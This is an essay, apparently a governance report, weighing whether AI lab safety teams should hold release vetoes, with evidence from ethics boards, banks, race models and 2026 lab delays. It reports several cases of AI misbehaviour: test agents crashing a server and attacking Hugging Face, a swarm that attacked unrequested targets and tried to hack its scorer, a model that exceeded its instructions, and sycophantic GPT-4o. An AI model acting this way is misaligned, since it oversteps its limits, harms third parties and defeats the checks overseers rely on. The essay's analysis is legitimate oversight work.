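OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the closest match to the proposal that opponents fear. Until 2026, nobody outside the company knew whether it had ever stopped anything, and its chair, Zico Kolter, had declined to say. On 12 May 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. Lopatto and Field (2026), reporting from the trial, wrote that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models".

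Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns to keep the nonprofit in control of OpenAI, quotes more of the transcript. Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information before its final review, and waiting for it had delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

The committee made two formal requests in about twenty months as an independent body, which is far from a standstill. Informal delays probably matter more, but nobody has published their number or length. They resemble the 32 days that applications in New South Wales spent with researchers, since time passes while the company gathers what the reviewers want. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that management could easily accept. Kolter was also defending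 his own committee's work in a lawsuit about whether OpenAI had stayed true to its mission.

Fortune (2025) reported that the committee had four members, and Kolter told the Associated Press that they consider the "entire swath" of safety and security issues, from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff of their own. An opponent would expect trouble from this design, since a small, part-time panel with such a wide remit could easily build up a backlog. But it could also end up approving whatever it receives, as the banks' change boards did.

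The concern in Not For Private Gain is too little intervention. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and within a week the agents had attacked Hugging Face. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings, but the people at OpenAI who could have stopped the work that summer erred by letting it continue.

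OpenAI's most visible delays of 2026 seem to have come from elsewhere in the company. In August, it slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes to the Preparedness Framework. In September, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow its releases. By Hunter's reasoning, a fair test of the veto would exclude all of this delay, since the company's own standards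 caused it.

### What makes a reviewing body slow

A review body's speed depends more on how much it has to review than on whether it can refuse. American ethics boards can exempt low-risk studies or review them faster, but the boards disagree about what counts as low risk. Robert Klitzman, a Columbia University psychiatrist, told Undark that there is no consensus even about drawing blood, and he wants the regulations to define minimal risk so that boards don't have to. DORA similarly lists treating all changes alike as a common mistake, because it leaves reviewers too little time for the dangerous ones. A safety team that had to approve every chatbot update would have the same problem. It would need a written test for which models it reviews, and someone else would have to apply the test so that a nervous team couldn't expand its own role.

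Errors last longer when there is no appeal. A researcher whose study an American board refuses can revise it or complain to the board's chair or the compliance office, but cannot appeal to a higher body. When several boards review one study, each can also impose its own conditions, and Hunter wants to remove duplicate reviews because they add delay without improving decisions. New Zealand and the United Kingdom have moved to centralised boards. This evidence includes no comparison of similar bodies with and without an appeal, so the case for one rests mostly on logic. An appeal to a body outside management would let a company correct a mistaken veto. It would also protect reviewers to some extent, because they would no longer be the only people to blame.

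Reviewers who understand the work make fewer irrelevant requests. In one finding reproduced by HHS, federal officials determined that the members present at a board's meetings lacked the expertise to judge the research before them. DORA similarly warns that members of change boards may be too far from a change to see its implications. But being close to the work can make reviewers less independent. Commercial ethics boards, which reviewed about half of American medical research by 2021, tend to be faster than university boards, but the companies whose studies they review pay them. In 2009, government investigators sent three commercial boards a proposal for a fictitious medical device with obvious dangers, and one approved it. Fast review doesn't always require that kind of dependence. In a study of a bank's mortgage lending, the reviewers usually decided within one or two days.

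A safety team inside an AI lab is close enough to the work to review a model during training, while the developers are still gathering evidence, which saves time. Whitney and Schneider point out that a review that runs alongside other work does not cause any deaths. Researchers used to apply for ethics approval while they were still settling the details of a study, but boards began to demand finished documents, down to the wording of newspaper advertisements, so the review had to come after everything else.

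Reviewers also work faster when someone tracks how long they take. New South Wales could separate the committees' 45 days from the researchers' 32 because somebody recorded both, but Hunter notes that many committees collect no such data. DORA advises companies to measure how long changes wait for outside approval. American regulators punished institutions for lapses in protecting subjects but had no matching penalty for delaying good research, and Koski describes what followed. OpenAI has not published when its committee asked for delays, how long they lasted or why it asked. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain urged the company to disclose this in its first annual report on its mission, so that the group could check that the committee is active enough. A critic who suspects the committee of obstruction would need the same information.

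## Whose view of risk a safety veto enforces

A safety team could review every model quickly and still block the wrong ones, because it first has to decide which harms count and how much weight to give each. Opponents say a veto would turn one group's judgment into company policy. This is a form of capture, in which one group's interests or outlook determine an organization's decisions.

People who make this objection often combine several claims. One is that safety staff think alike and give catastrophe more weight than everyday harm or lost benefits. Another is that safety frameworks cover only a few dangers, so a veto based on them would miss the rest. Some opponents expect that leaders would respond to a veto by filling safety jobs with people who find fewer problems. Others suspect that companies use safety arguments to protect themselves from cheaper rivals. These claims need different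 evidence, and fixing one problem can make another worse.

### What safety staff worry about

Members of a safety team may share an outlook on risk, partly because of recruitment. People who think AI might kill millions have more reason than most to apply to a team that tries to prevent it, and whoever hires them will probably value that concern. Once hired, they work on the worst things a model could do and rarely meet the customers who would benefit from it. Even careful people could then give unlikely disasters too much weight.

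In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, quoted experts who thought that attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction, "takes the air out of more pressing issues". Some people at the labs hold stark views about this risk. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

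This is weak evidence about safety teams. A director can learn little about the staff who stayed from one researcher who left, and a complaint about attention doesn't measure anyone's beliefs. Specialists can also disagree about the same model. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the share of misaligned outcomes on one computer-use benchmark was 3.4%, down from 18.8% for an earlier model. But Astra's written reasoning, which developers read to see what a model is doing, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A reviewer who mainly wants models to misbehave less would count Astra as progress, while one who fears a model that can hide its misbehaviour might have refused it on the same evidence.

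If safety staff all think that a certain safeguard is easy to defeat, they are using the expertise the company hired them for. But they have no special authority to decide for everyone else that preventing one death from a cyberattack matters more than preventing ten through faster medical research, even if they all agree, because that is a value judgment. The worked example keeps technical and value judgments separate, because reviewers judge how likely a release is to do harm, while a board can set the break-even ratio itself and tell the veto holder to apply it.

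Values can still influence the estimates, since a frightened reviewer will tend to give disaster a higher probability. Adding reviewers from the same team wouldn't help much, because colleagues with the same training and fears will often make the same mistake.

### The GPT-4o update

A model can pass every test for the dangers in OpenAI's framework and still hurt people.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed OpenAI's review. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together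 the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. The company also tested answers on topics such as suicide and health, but it used its tests for invented facts and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model.

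Experienced model designers also tried the update by hand, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Faced with these conflicting signals, the company launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

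This launch was a false pass, but a safety team veto would probably not have prevented it, because the safety tests gave the team no grounds to object. The people with doubts were model designers, whose doubts rested only on an impression. Letting each of them block the launch might have avoided the mistake, but it would also have let several people block releases on a feeling. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and somebody will dislike the tone of almost any such update.

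OpenAI responded by promising to widen its grounds for blocking a launch to include problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback. These promises bind the company as a whole but do not give its testers the right to stop a release.

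A broader list of grounds for a veto catches more kinds of harm, but it also makes it easier for reviewers to impose their own tastes. They could cite "personality" to block a model for being too blunt, too chatty or too willing to joke. A written standard limits that discretion. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so a reviewer who cited that passage would have been enforcing the company's own rule.

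The remit of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is already broader than the framework's list, since it includes chatbots' effects on mental health, which can be fatal. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) notes that California parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death after their teenage son killed himself following long conversations with ChatGPT. A single death falls far below the framework's threshold for severe harm. But even a committee with a wide remit depends on the evidence that staff bring it, and in April 2025 nobody at OpenAI was running a pre-release test for the behaviour that went wrong.

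### Product judgments inside a safety standard

Once a company treats a model's behaviour as a safety matter, its safety reviewers start making decisions that look like ordinary product design. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, CBS News quoted Saachi Jain on the trade-off OpenAI faced between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness" when it "hits friction". GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but did not stay within its instructions well enough.

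Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to repair a program, and the agent finds that a file it needs is locked. It can stop and ask, which wastes the customer's time if somebody locked the file by mistake, or it can look for a way around the lock, which could amount to breaking in. OpenAI can test how often a model does each, but testing can't determine how many needless interruptions are worth accepting to prevent one intrusion. A hospital and a lone programmer might reasonably choose different numbers.

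Opponents of a veto are right that a safety reviewer who blocks an AI agent's release is also deciding how much help customers will get. But customers don't bear all the risk. If the agent enters someone else's computer, the owner of that computer never agreed to the risk. That is a good reason to involve someone in the decision other than the head of the product, whose job is to please customers.

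Product staff make safety judgments too. Training GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings must have looked like a sensible way to give them what they wanted, but it probably made the model more likely to agree with people when it shouldn't have. Because safety and product decisions overlap, a company cannot solve the problem by assigning them to separate teams.

### Who gets the job

One proposal for OpenAI would give a veto to the chair of its Safety Advisory Group and the head of its preparedness team. One objection is that this power would change who holds those posts. A chief executive can tolerate a stubborn expert as an adviser, because an adviser can only try to persuade. If the same expert could stop a launch, the executive would have a strong reason to choose someone easier to work with. The fair comparison is therefore between the person leaders would trust with a veto and the person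 they would hire to give advice, rather than between the same person with and without a veto.

In the worked example, the safety reviewer catches 80% of the harmful releases that management misses. If that reviewer only advises and leadership heeds half of the correct warnings, the company still stops 40% of those releases. A weaker reviewer with a veto would prevent less harm if they caught fewer than 40%. If leadership heeded 80% of the correct warnings, the weaker reviewer would have to catch at least 64% to do as well. A weaker reviewer might also block fewer good releases, which would offset some of the loss.

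Leaders who dislike being contradicted may choose agreeable advisers even when the role carries no veto, since an adviser can embarrass them by resigning or speaking to the press. The argument also assumes that management fills the post, so it has less force against a committee of directors who don't report to management, such as OpenAI's, although directors may prefer agreeable colleagues too. A company is unlikely to find out how much a veto changed its choice, because it can't observe whom it would have chosen without one.

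### Chief risk officers at American banks

Banks offer some evidence of what happens when companies promote their risk specialists. In the early 2000s, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and other scandals, American regulators and lawmakers pressed large companies to manage risk better. Many banks responded by appointing a chief risk officer, a senior executive in charge of risk across the whole bank. The share of large banks with one rose from under 1% in 2000 to nearly 27% in 2008.

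In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied how chief risk officers affected the use of derivatives at the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a loan. A University of Toronto summary reports that banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to make heavy use of the riskiest kinds, which are over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives. Banks trade these directly with one another, without an exchange. Having a chief risk officer made no such difference to the use of futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

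The best-known example is JPMorgan, which promoted a chief risk officer in 2002. By 2008, the loans and other assets underlying its credit derivatives had grown more than twentyfold. This growth does not show the officer's effect, because large banks as a group sharply increased their holdings of the riskier contracts after 2002. Comparing banks with and without a chief risk officer is more informative. The contrast between the two kinds of derivative strengthens that comparison, because a bank that was simply trading more would probably have bought more of both.

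Pernell and her colleagues gave two explanations. One was the officers' own agenda. Risk managers had become important during the banking crises of the 1980s and lost influence in the boom of the 1990s, when few people worried about insolvency. To show their value, they began to present themselves as able to raise profits. The officers aimed to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", the profit a bank earns for the risk it takes, and treated a wide safety margin as waste. According to the American Sociological Association's announcement of the study (Newswise, 2017), they also saw derivatives as a way to bring risk up to the allowed limits.

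Pernell and her colleagues called their other explanation "organizational licensing". They argued that once a bank had a senior risk officer, its trading desk managers did less to police themselves. They saw this as similar, at the level of a whole bank, to what psychologists call moral licensing, people's tendency to behave less carefully after doing something responsible.

Both effects could occur at an AI company, and together they could make a veto worse than having none. Suppose the veto holder catches only 40% of what management misses, and management relaxes and stops 30% of harmful releases instead of 60%. Of ten harmful candidates, management would pass seven, and the veto holder would let out 4.2 of those, compared with the four that management let out alone in the worked example.

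At the banks, the specialists adopted the aims of the business. Opponents of a safety veto usually fear the opposite, that specialists will impose too much caution on the business. A lab would repeat much of the banks' arrangement if it appointed a single safety executive who sat beside the product chiefs, shared their bonus scheme and had to justify the post every year.

The study is a limited guide to vetoes. Banks choose whether to appoint a chief risk officer, and those that planned to expand into derivatives may have been more likely to do so. The researchers also studied whether banks had the post, and an officer's job included helping the bank use its risk limits fully. Someone who can only refuse a release has less opportunity to promote risk-taking, but can still approve too much. Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before 2008 but had far less trouble with derivatives.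 Pernell wondered whether Canadian officers had a different agenda or whether chief executives and investors kept them in line. If either guess is right, the title alone does not determine the direction of capture.

### Protection from competitors

The suspicion that safety serves the leading companies first arose over regulation. In 2023, Howard responded to a proposal that governments set standards for the most capable models and possibly require licences to develop them. He pointed out that many of the proposal's authors had connections to OpenAI, Google or organisations funded by those companies' investors. He argued that licensing would make it harder for newcomers to compete and would give the licensing board extraordinary power, which the big companies would then try to control.

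Howard's deeper worry was unequal access. He argued that a general-purpose model can do harm in so many ways that a developer can make it safe only by giving the public a restricted version, while insiders keep the full one. If AI became very powerful, those insiders would have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Howard preferred rules on harmful uses, arguing that developing a model could not by itself hurt anyone. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any public release of the models involved.

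By 2026, the suspicion extended to American labs' calls to slow down. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing was "very suspicious", because Chinese developers were undercutting the American labs on price with models that anyone can download. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both accept that the labs' safety concerns are sincere but think that commercial worries also give them a reason to want a slowdown. Von Thun concludes that the companies should not decide for themselves what counts as safe.

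An internal veto is a poor tool for holding back rivals because, unlike a licensing requirement, which keeps competitors out, it delays only the products of the company that adopts it. The suspicion that a veto serves to hold back rivals is more plausible if governments require every developer to keep a safety team with one. A company with thousands of staff would barely notice the expense, but a small one might have to give up developing models.

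Howard's worry about access also applies to a veto that covers only public release. The company could withhold a model from customers on safety grounds and keep using it to write software or train its successor. The company's employees would then have the best model while everyone else waited. Extending the veto to internal deployment would remove that advantage.

### Management's outlook and the length of the list

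Executives who decide alone also enforce a view of risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's leaders gave more weight to users' approval than to their own testers' unease. CBS News quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, calling warnings of extinction "doomsday narratives", and David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, saying that the warnings were "becoming a panic". A lab executive who agreed with them would read the same test results very differently from Coxon. Sacks also thinks that AI companies should manage safety risks themselves, and anyone who agrees has more reason to care whether a company's internal checks work.

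Even if the safety team had a veto, management would still choose which models to build and could still hold back a release itself. A company can also limit the veto to harms named in advance, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, so that reviewers could not block a model because they disliked its personality. But the veto would then not cover harms missing from the list, and would not have applied to the GPT-4o update. The wording would also matter in borderline cases. For example, a veto over unauthorised access would cover a model that ignored the limits of its instructions, but a veto over dangerous cyber capabilities might not.

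A short list is easier to defend when the company can quickly reverse the mistakes that get through. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o about five days after it began rolling out the update, which it could not have done if it had published the weights. But the company also has to notice the problem. The update's sycophancy was obvious within days, whereas emotional dependence on a chatbot might build up over months before anyone at the company saw a reason to withdraw the model.

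## Whether blocked releases move users to less careful competitors

A veto binds only the company that adopts it. If one lab's safety team holds back a model, customers can go to another lab, and so can the criminals the team was worried about. Opponents of a veto say it changes who supplies the dangerous model without removing the danger. This movement of users or harm to another developer is called displacement. The objection lets an executive defend a risky release as the responsible choice, so a director needs to know what it assumes.

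The argument assumes that a competitor will offer a model of similar ability before the veto holder would have allowed the release. The time the competitor takes is called the replacement lag. The argument also assumes that users will switch when the competitor's model arrives, although some will wait or keep using an older model. Finally, it assumes that the competitor is less careful. If both labs are equally careful, the competitor's model causes the same harm the blocked model would have caused, and the main effect is that the blocked company loses sales.

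These assumptions can hold for some users and fail for others. A bank that has built its software around one lab's models may prefer to wait three months for the next one. Someone who wants help breaking into the bank is not tied to any lab and will try whatever model is available.

Another version of the argument is that a developer that pauses loses influence. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

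### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could make developers less careful. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds; otherwise, the project ends in disaster.

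Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. When µ and *e* equal 1, two teams choose 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. Halving *e*, the enmity between teams, eliminates the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five.

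The model comes closest to the displacement argument when every team can see how capable the others are. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The second team can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest safety level at which the second team has no reason to overtake, so the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be. With maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

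Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a lab bound by a veto, but their rules imply how it would fare. Take two labs with maximum enmity, with the leader 0.3 ahead, and suppose a veto forces the leader to choose complete safety. The second lab can now win with a safety level just under 0.7. The careful lab loses, as opponents predict, but the risk of disaster falls from 70% to about 30% because its rival can win while taking more precautions.

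The result reverses if a third lab is only 0.1 behind the second. The second lab can then keep its lead only with a safety level of 0.1, which raises the risk to 90%. A veto that demands complete safety also raises the risk in the two-lab race if the leader is more than 0.5 ahead, because the leader could have won with a safer project than its rival's. Whether one lab's restraint reduces the risk therefore depends partly on how close together the labs behind it are.

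The model assumes a single race with one winner, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real labs release AI systems every few months and share the market, and a lab in third place can still do harm. The model also treats precautions only as a handicap, although some customers will pay for a system that behaves reliably.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), responds to the displacement argument by saying that a careful lab can raise other labs' standards through a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But he concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,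 the blogger thezvi answers that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into races towards both safety and more powerful AI, and that it could still set an example from second place.

Some evidence suggests that labs copy each other's safety practices. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators inside the company the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Thezvi complains that neither has fully kept its promise, because the evaluators might see valuable trade secrets. Admitting evaluators is much cheaper than delaying a model, so a lab that copies a competitor's evaluator policy may not copy its delays.

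### Competitor clauses

Two leading labs have written the displacement argument into their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information showing that it does. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

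The argument executives usually make, that a competitor is about to release something similar, does not meet these conditions, because the clause requires a release that has already happened. But if a rival loosens its protections again, OpenAI can follow, as long as it stays slightly stricter. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar ratchet, in which each team gives up a little safety in response to the others. Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary reviews, in which the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk already posed by other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

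Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Under version 3 of its policy, some commitments depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

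That leaves out the situation opponents of a veto usually describe, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, which may be the normal one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company seldom has clear evidence about what its rivals will do next, so it could be hard to show that either condition holds even when it does.

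*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to reach that finding. A veto tied to thresholds could likewise make the people who run the tests reluctant to report a result that would stop the launch.

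The case against a fixed promise to pause is weaker when applied to a veto. A promise that ignores competitors can force a company to wait even when waiting achieves nothing. The holder of a veto can consider whether a substitute is coming and approve the release if blocking it would only move the harm elsewhere. But safety staff may know a lot about the model and little about competitors' plans, so they would depend for evidence on the sales and strategy teams, which want the launch.

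### How long a delay can last before it backfires

Suppose a veto delays a release by *D* months and a rival matches the model after *L* months. The rival's model allows *r* times as much misuse per month as the blocked model would have. Misusers use whichever model is available, and prefer the first lab's if both are.

Without the veto, there are *D* months of misuse at the first lab's rate. With it, there is none for *L* months, followed by *D* − *L* months at *r* times that rate. When the delay is longer than the lag, total misuse falls only if:

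*r* < *D*/(*D* − *L*)

For a six-month delay and a four-month lag, the limit is 3. If the rival allows twice the misuse, the veto cuts total misuse from six months' worth to four. If the rival allows four times the misuse, the total rises to eight. If the lag is at least as long as the delay, the veto reduces misuse however careless the rival is, and the table lists the limit as "any".

| Replacement lag | Six-week delay | Four-month delay | Six-month delay | Twelve-month delay |
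|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | any | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | any | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | any | any | 3 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | any | any | any | 2.4 |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimates a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Amodei's estimate for Chinese models is six to twelve months at most. On these estimates, a six-week veto would almost never lead misusers to an equivalent open model. A six-month veto would usually reduce misuse unless the open model arrived early and allowed more than three times as much misuse. A year-long veto is much harder to defend.

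For open models, *r* could well be above 3. Their developers can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them, and users can train away their refusals. That seems to favour the opponents of a veto, but it also undermines their assumption about what misusers prefer, because someone planning an attack would normally choose the model with the fewest restrictions. If an equally capable open model exists, that person will use it whether or not the careful lab has released its own. The veto then prevents *L* months of misuse and adds none. It would backfire only if misusers chose a monitored model over an equally capable unmonitored one, perhaps because it is easier to use.

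If only half of the misusers switch to the rival, the limit in the six-month example doubles to 6. If they all switch and stay with the rival for six months after the first lab releases its model, the limit falls to 1.5. When a company holds back a model for long enough to change people's habits, the damage therefore continues after the release.

Withholding a model can also lengthen the lag, because it prevents rivals from training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. The measured lags mostly involve models that the leading lab released, so they may understate how long rivals would take without distillation.

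The formula also leaves out what defenders do while they wait. Misuse in the fifth month does less damage if companies have spent the first four repairing their software. Amodei says that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that other companies are finding problems on a similar scale (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). With that much to repair, a few months' notice could be valuable even if a careless rival releases its model the day the notice runs out.

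### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic had trained a model of its powerful Mythos class by February 2026 but did not release one to the public until June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that the company held the model back for four months. During that time, Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, for work on cyber defence. *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on Amodei's statement, quotes him as saying that the wait gave many companies time to strengthen their systems.

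Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei's estimate that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei gave this estimate months after the event, while defending his company's record against a critic. If the lead was longer than four months, no rival matched Mythos before its release, and the delay moved no users to a rival. OpenAI designated its first Critical model, Astra, on 1 September, about seven months after Anthropic had its model. The companies measure danger differently, so this is only a rough guide to the lag.

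OpenAI decided in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and by late November its rivals had released several models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Customers who wanted a better coding agent therefore had an alternative within about seven weeks.

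It is much less clear that they went to a less careful company. OpenAI withheld its model because it did not reliably stay within its instructions, so moving users to rivals would have made things worse only if the rivals' agents exceeded their instructions more often. Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei that repeats other outlets' stories, is a weak source and gives no information about Google's safeguards. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare Neon with the unreleased model.

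Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that Google also restricted access to Argon at first, after announcing it on 30 September. Google was releasing Gemini 4 models about two weeks later. Even if Argon was not one of them, anyone waiting for it could soon get a related model from the same company.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had pushed back pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by then. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that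 the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale, including the updates of 9 November, so customers who could not get the next model did not have to switch to a competitor.

Six weeks is well within the range where the formula predicts no displacement, but the training delay could matter more than its length suggests. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. Competitors may have sped up too, which would shorten the replacement lag.

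OpenAI and Anthropic both held something back that autumn, but this is weak evidence that one lab's restraint leads others to hold back. OpenAI acted after its own agents caused trouble and its staff raised concerns about the new model. Amodei said that Anthropic's delay was not a response to any incident. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so rivals had at least a month's warning before the November announcement. Google released models during that month. Critics cited by Freedom Bunker contrasted Google's pace with Amodei's appeal for a slowdown.

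A rival that wanted to match the delay would also struggle to verify it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A competitor can see that a model hasn't been released, but it has to take Anthropic's word about a training run.

The rise in Anthropic's shares after the announcement doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened, as Nolan reported, and 15.9% by the close, according to WPXI. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors, so the rise could suggest that investors didn't fear losing customers. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, according to Tech Trenches, and Nolan mentions weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The rise also doesn't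 measure how many users switched, which is the most important number for the displacement argument.

### Leakage in climate policy

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one country charges steelmakers for their carbon emissions, production may move to a country that doesn't. Economists measure this "carbon leakage" as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home, so at 100% the policy doesn't reduce global emissions.

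The equivalent ratio for a veto is *r*(*D* − *L*)/*D*, where *D* is the delay, *L* is the rival's lag, and *r* is the misuse the rival allows relative to the lab. For a six-month delay and a four-month lag, the ratio is 33% if the rival is equally careful and 100% if the rival allows three times the misuse. The veto reduces harm if the ratio is below 100%, and people who object that some users will switch have shown only that it is above zero.

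Branger and Quirion (2014) combined 25 studies of climate policies, most of them simulations. Without border measures to protect industry, estimates of leakage ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%. Later studies of actual trade gave mixed results. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had caused leakage in manufacturing. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, increased the carbon contained in their imports from countries without targets by about 8%.

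Displacement is probably higher in AI. A steel company needs years and a lot of money to move a plant, while a programmer can often switch to another lab's model in an afternoon. European governments also gave many exposed companies free emission permits, which partly explains the low leakage there. The climate evidence is still useful because it shows that the business that moves elsewhere can be only a small part of the total.

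### Harm before release

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI's own testing of unreleased models. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) relays Amodei's description of a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that scored them.

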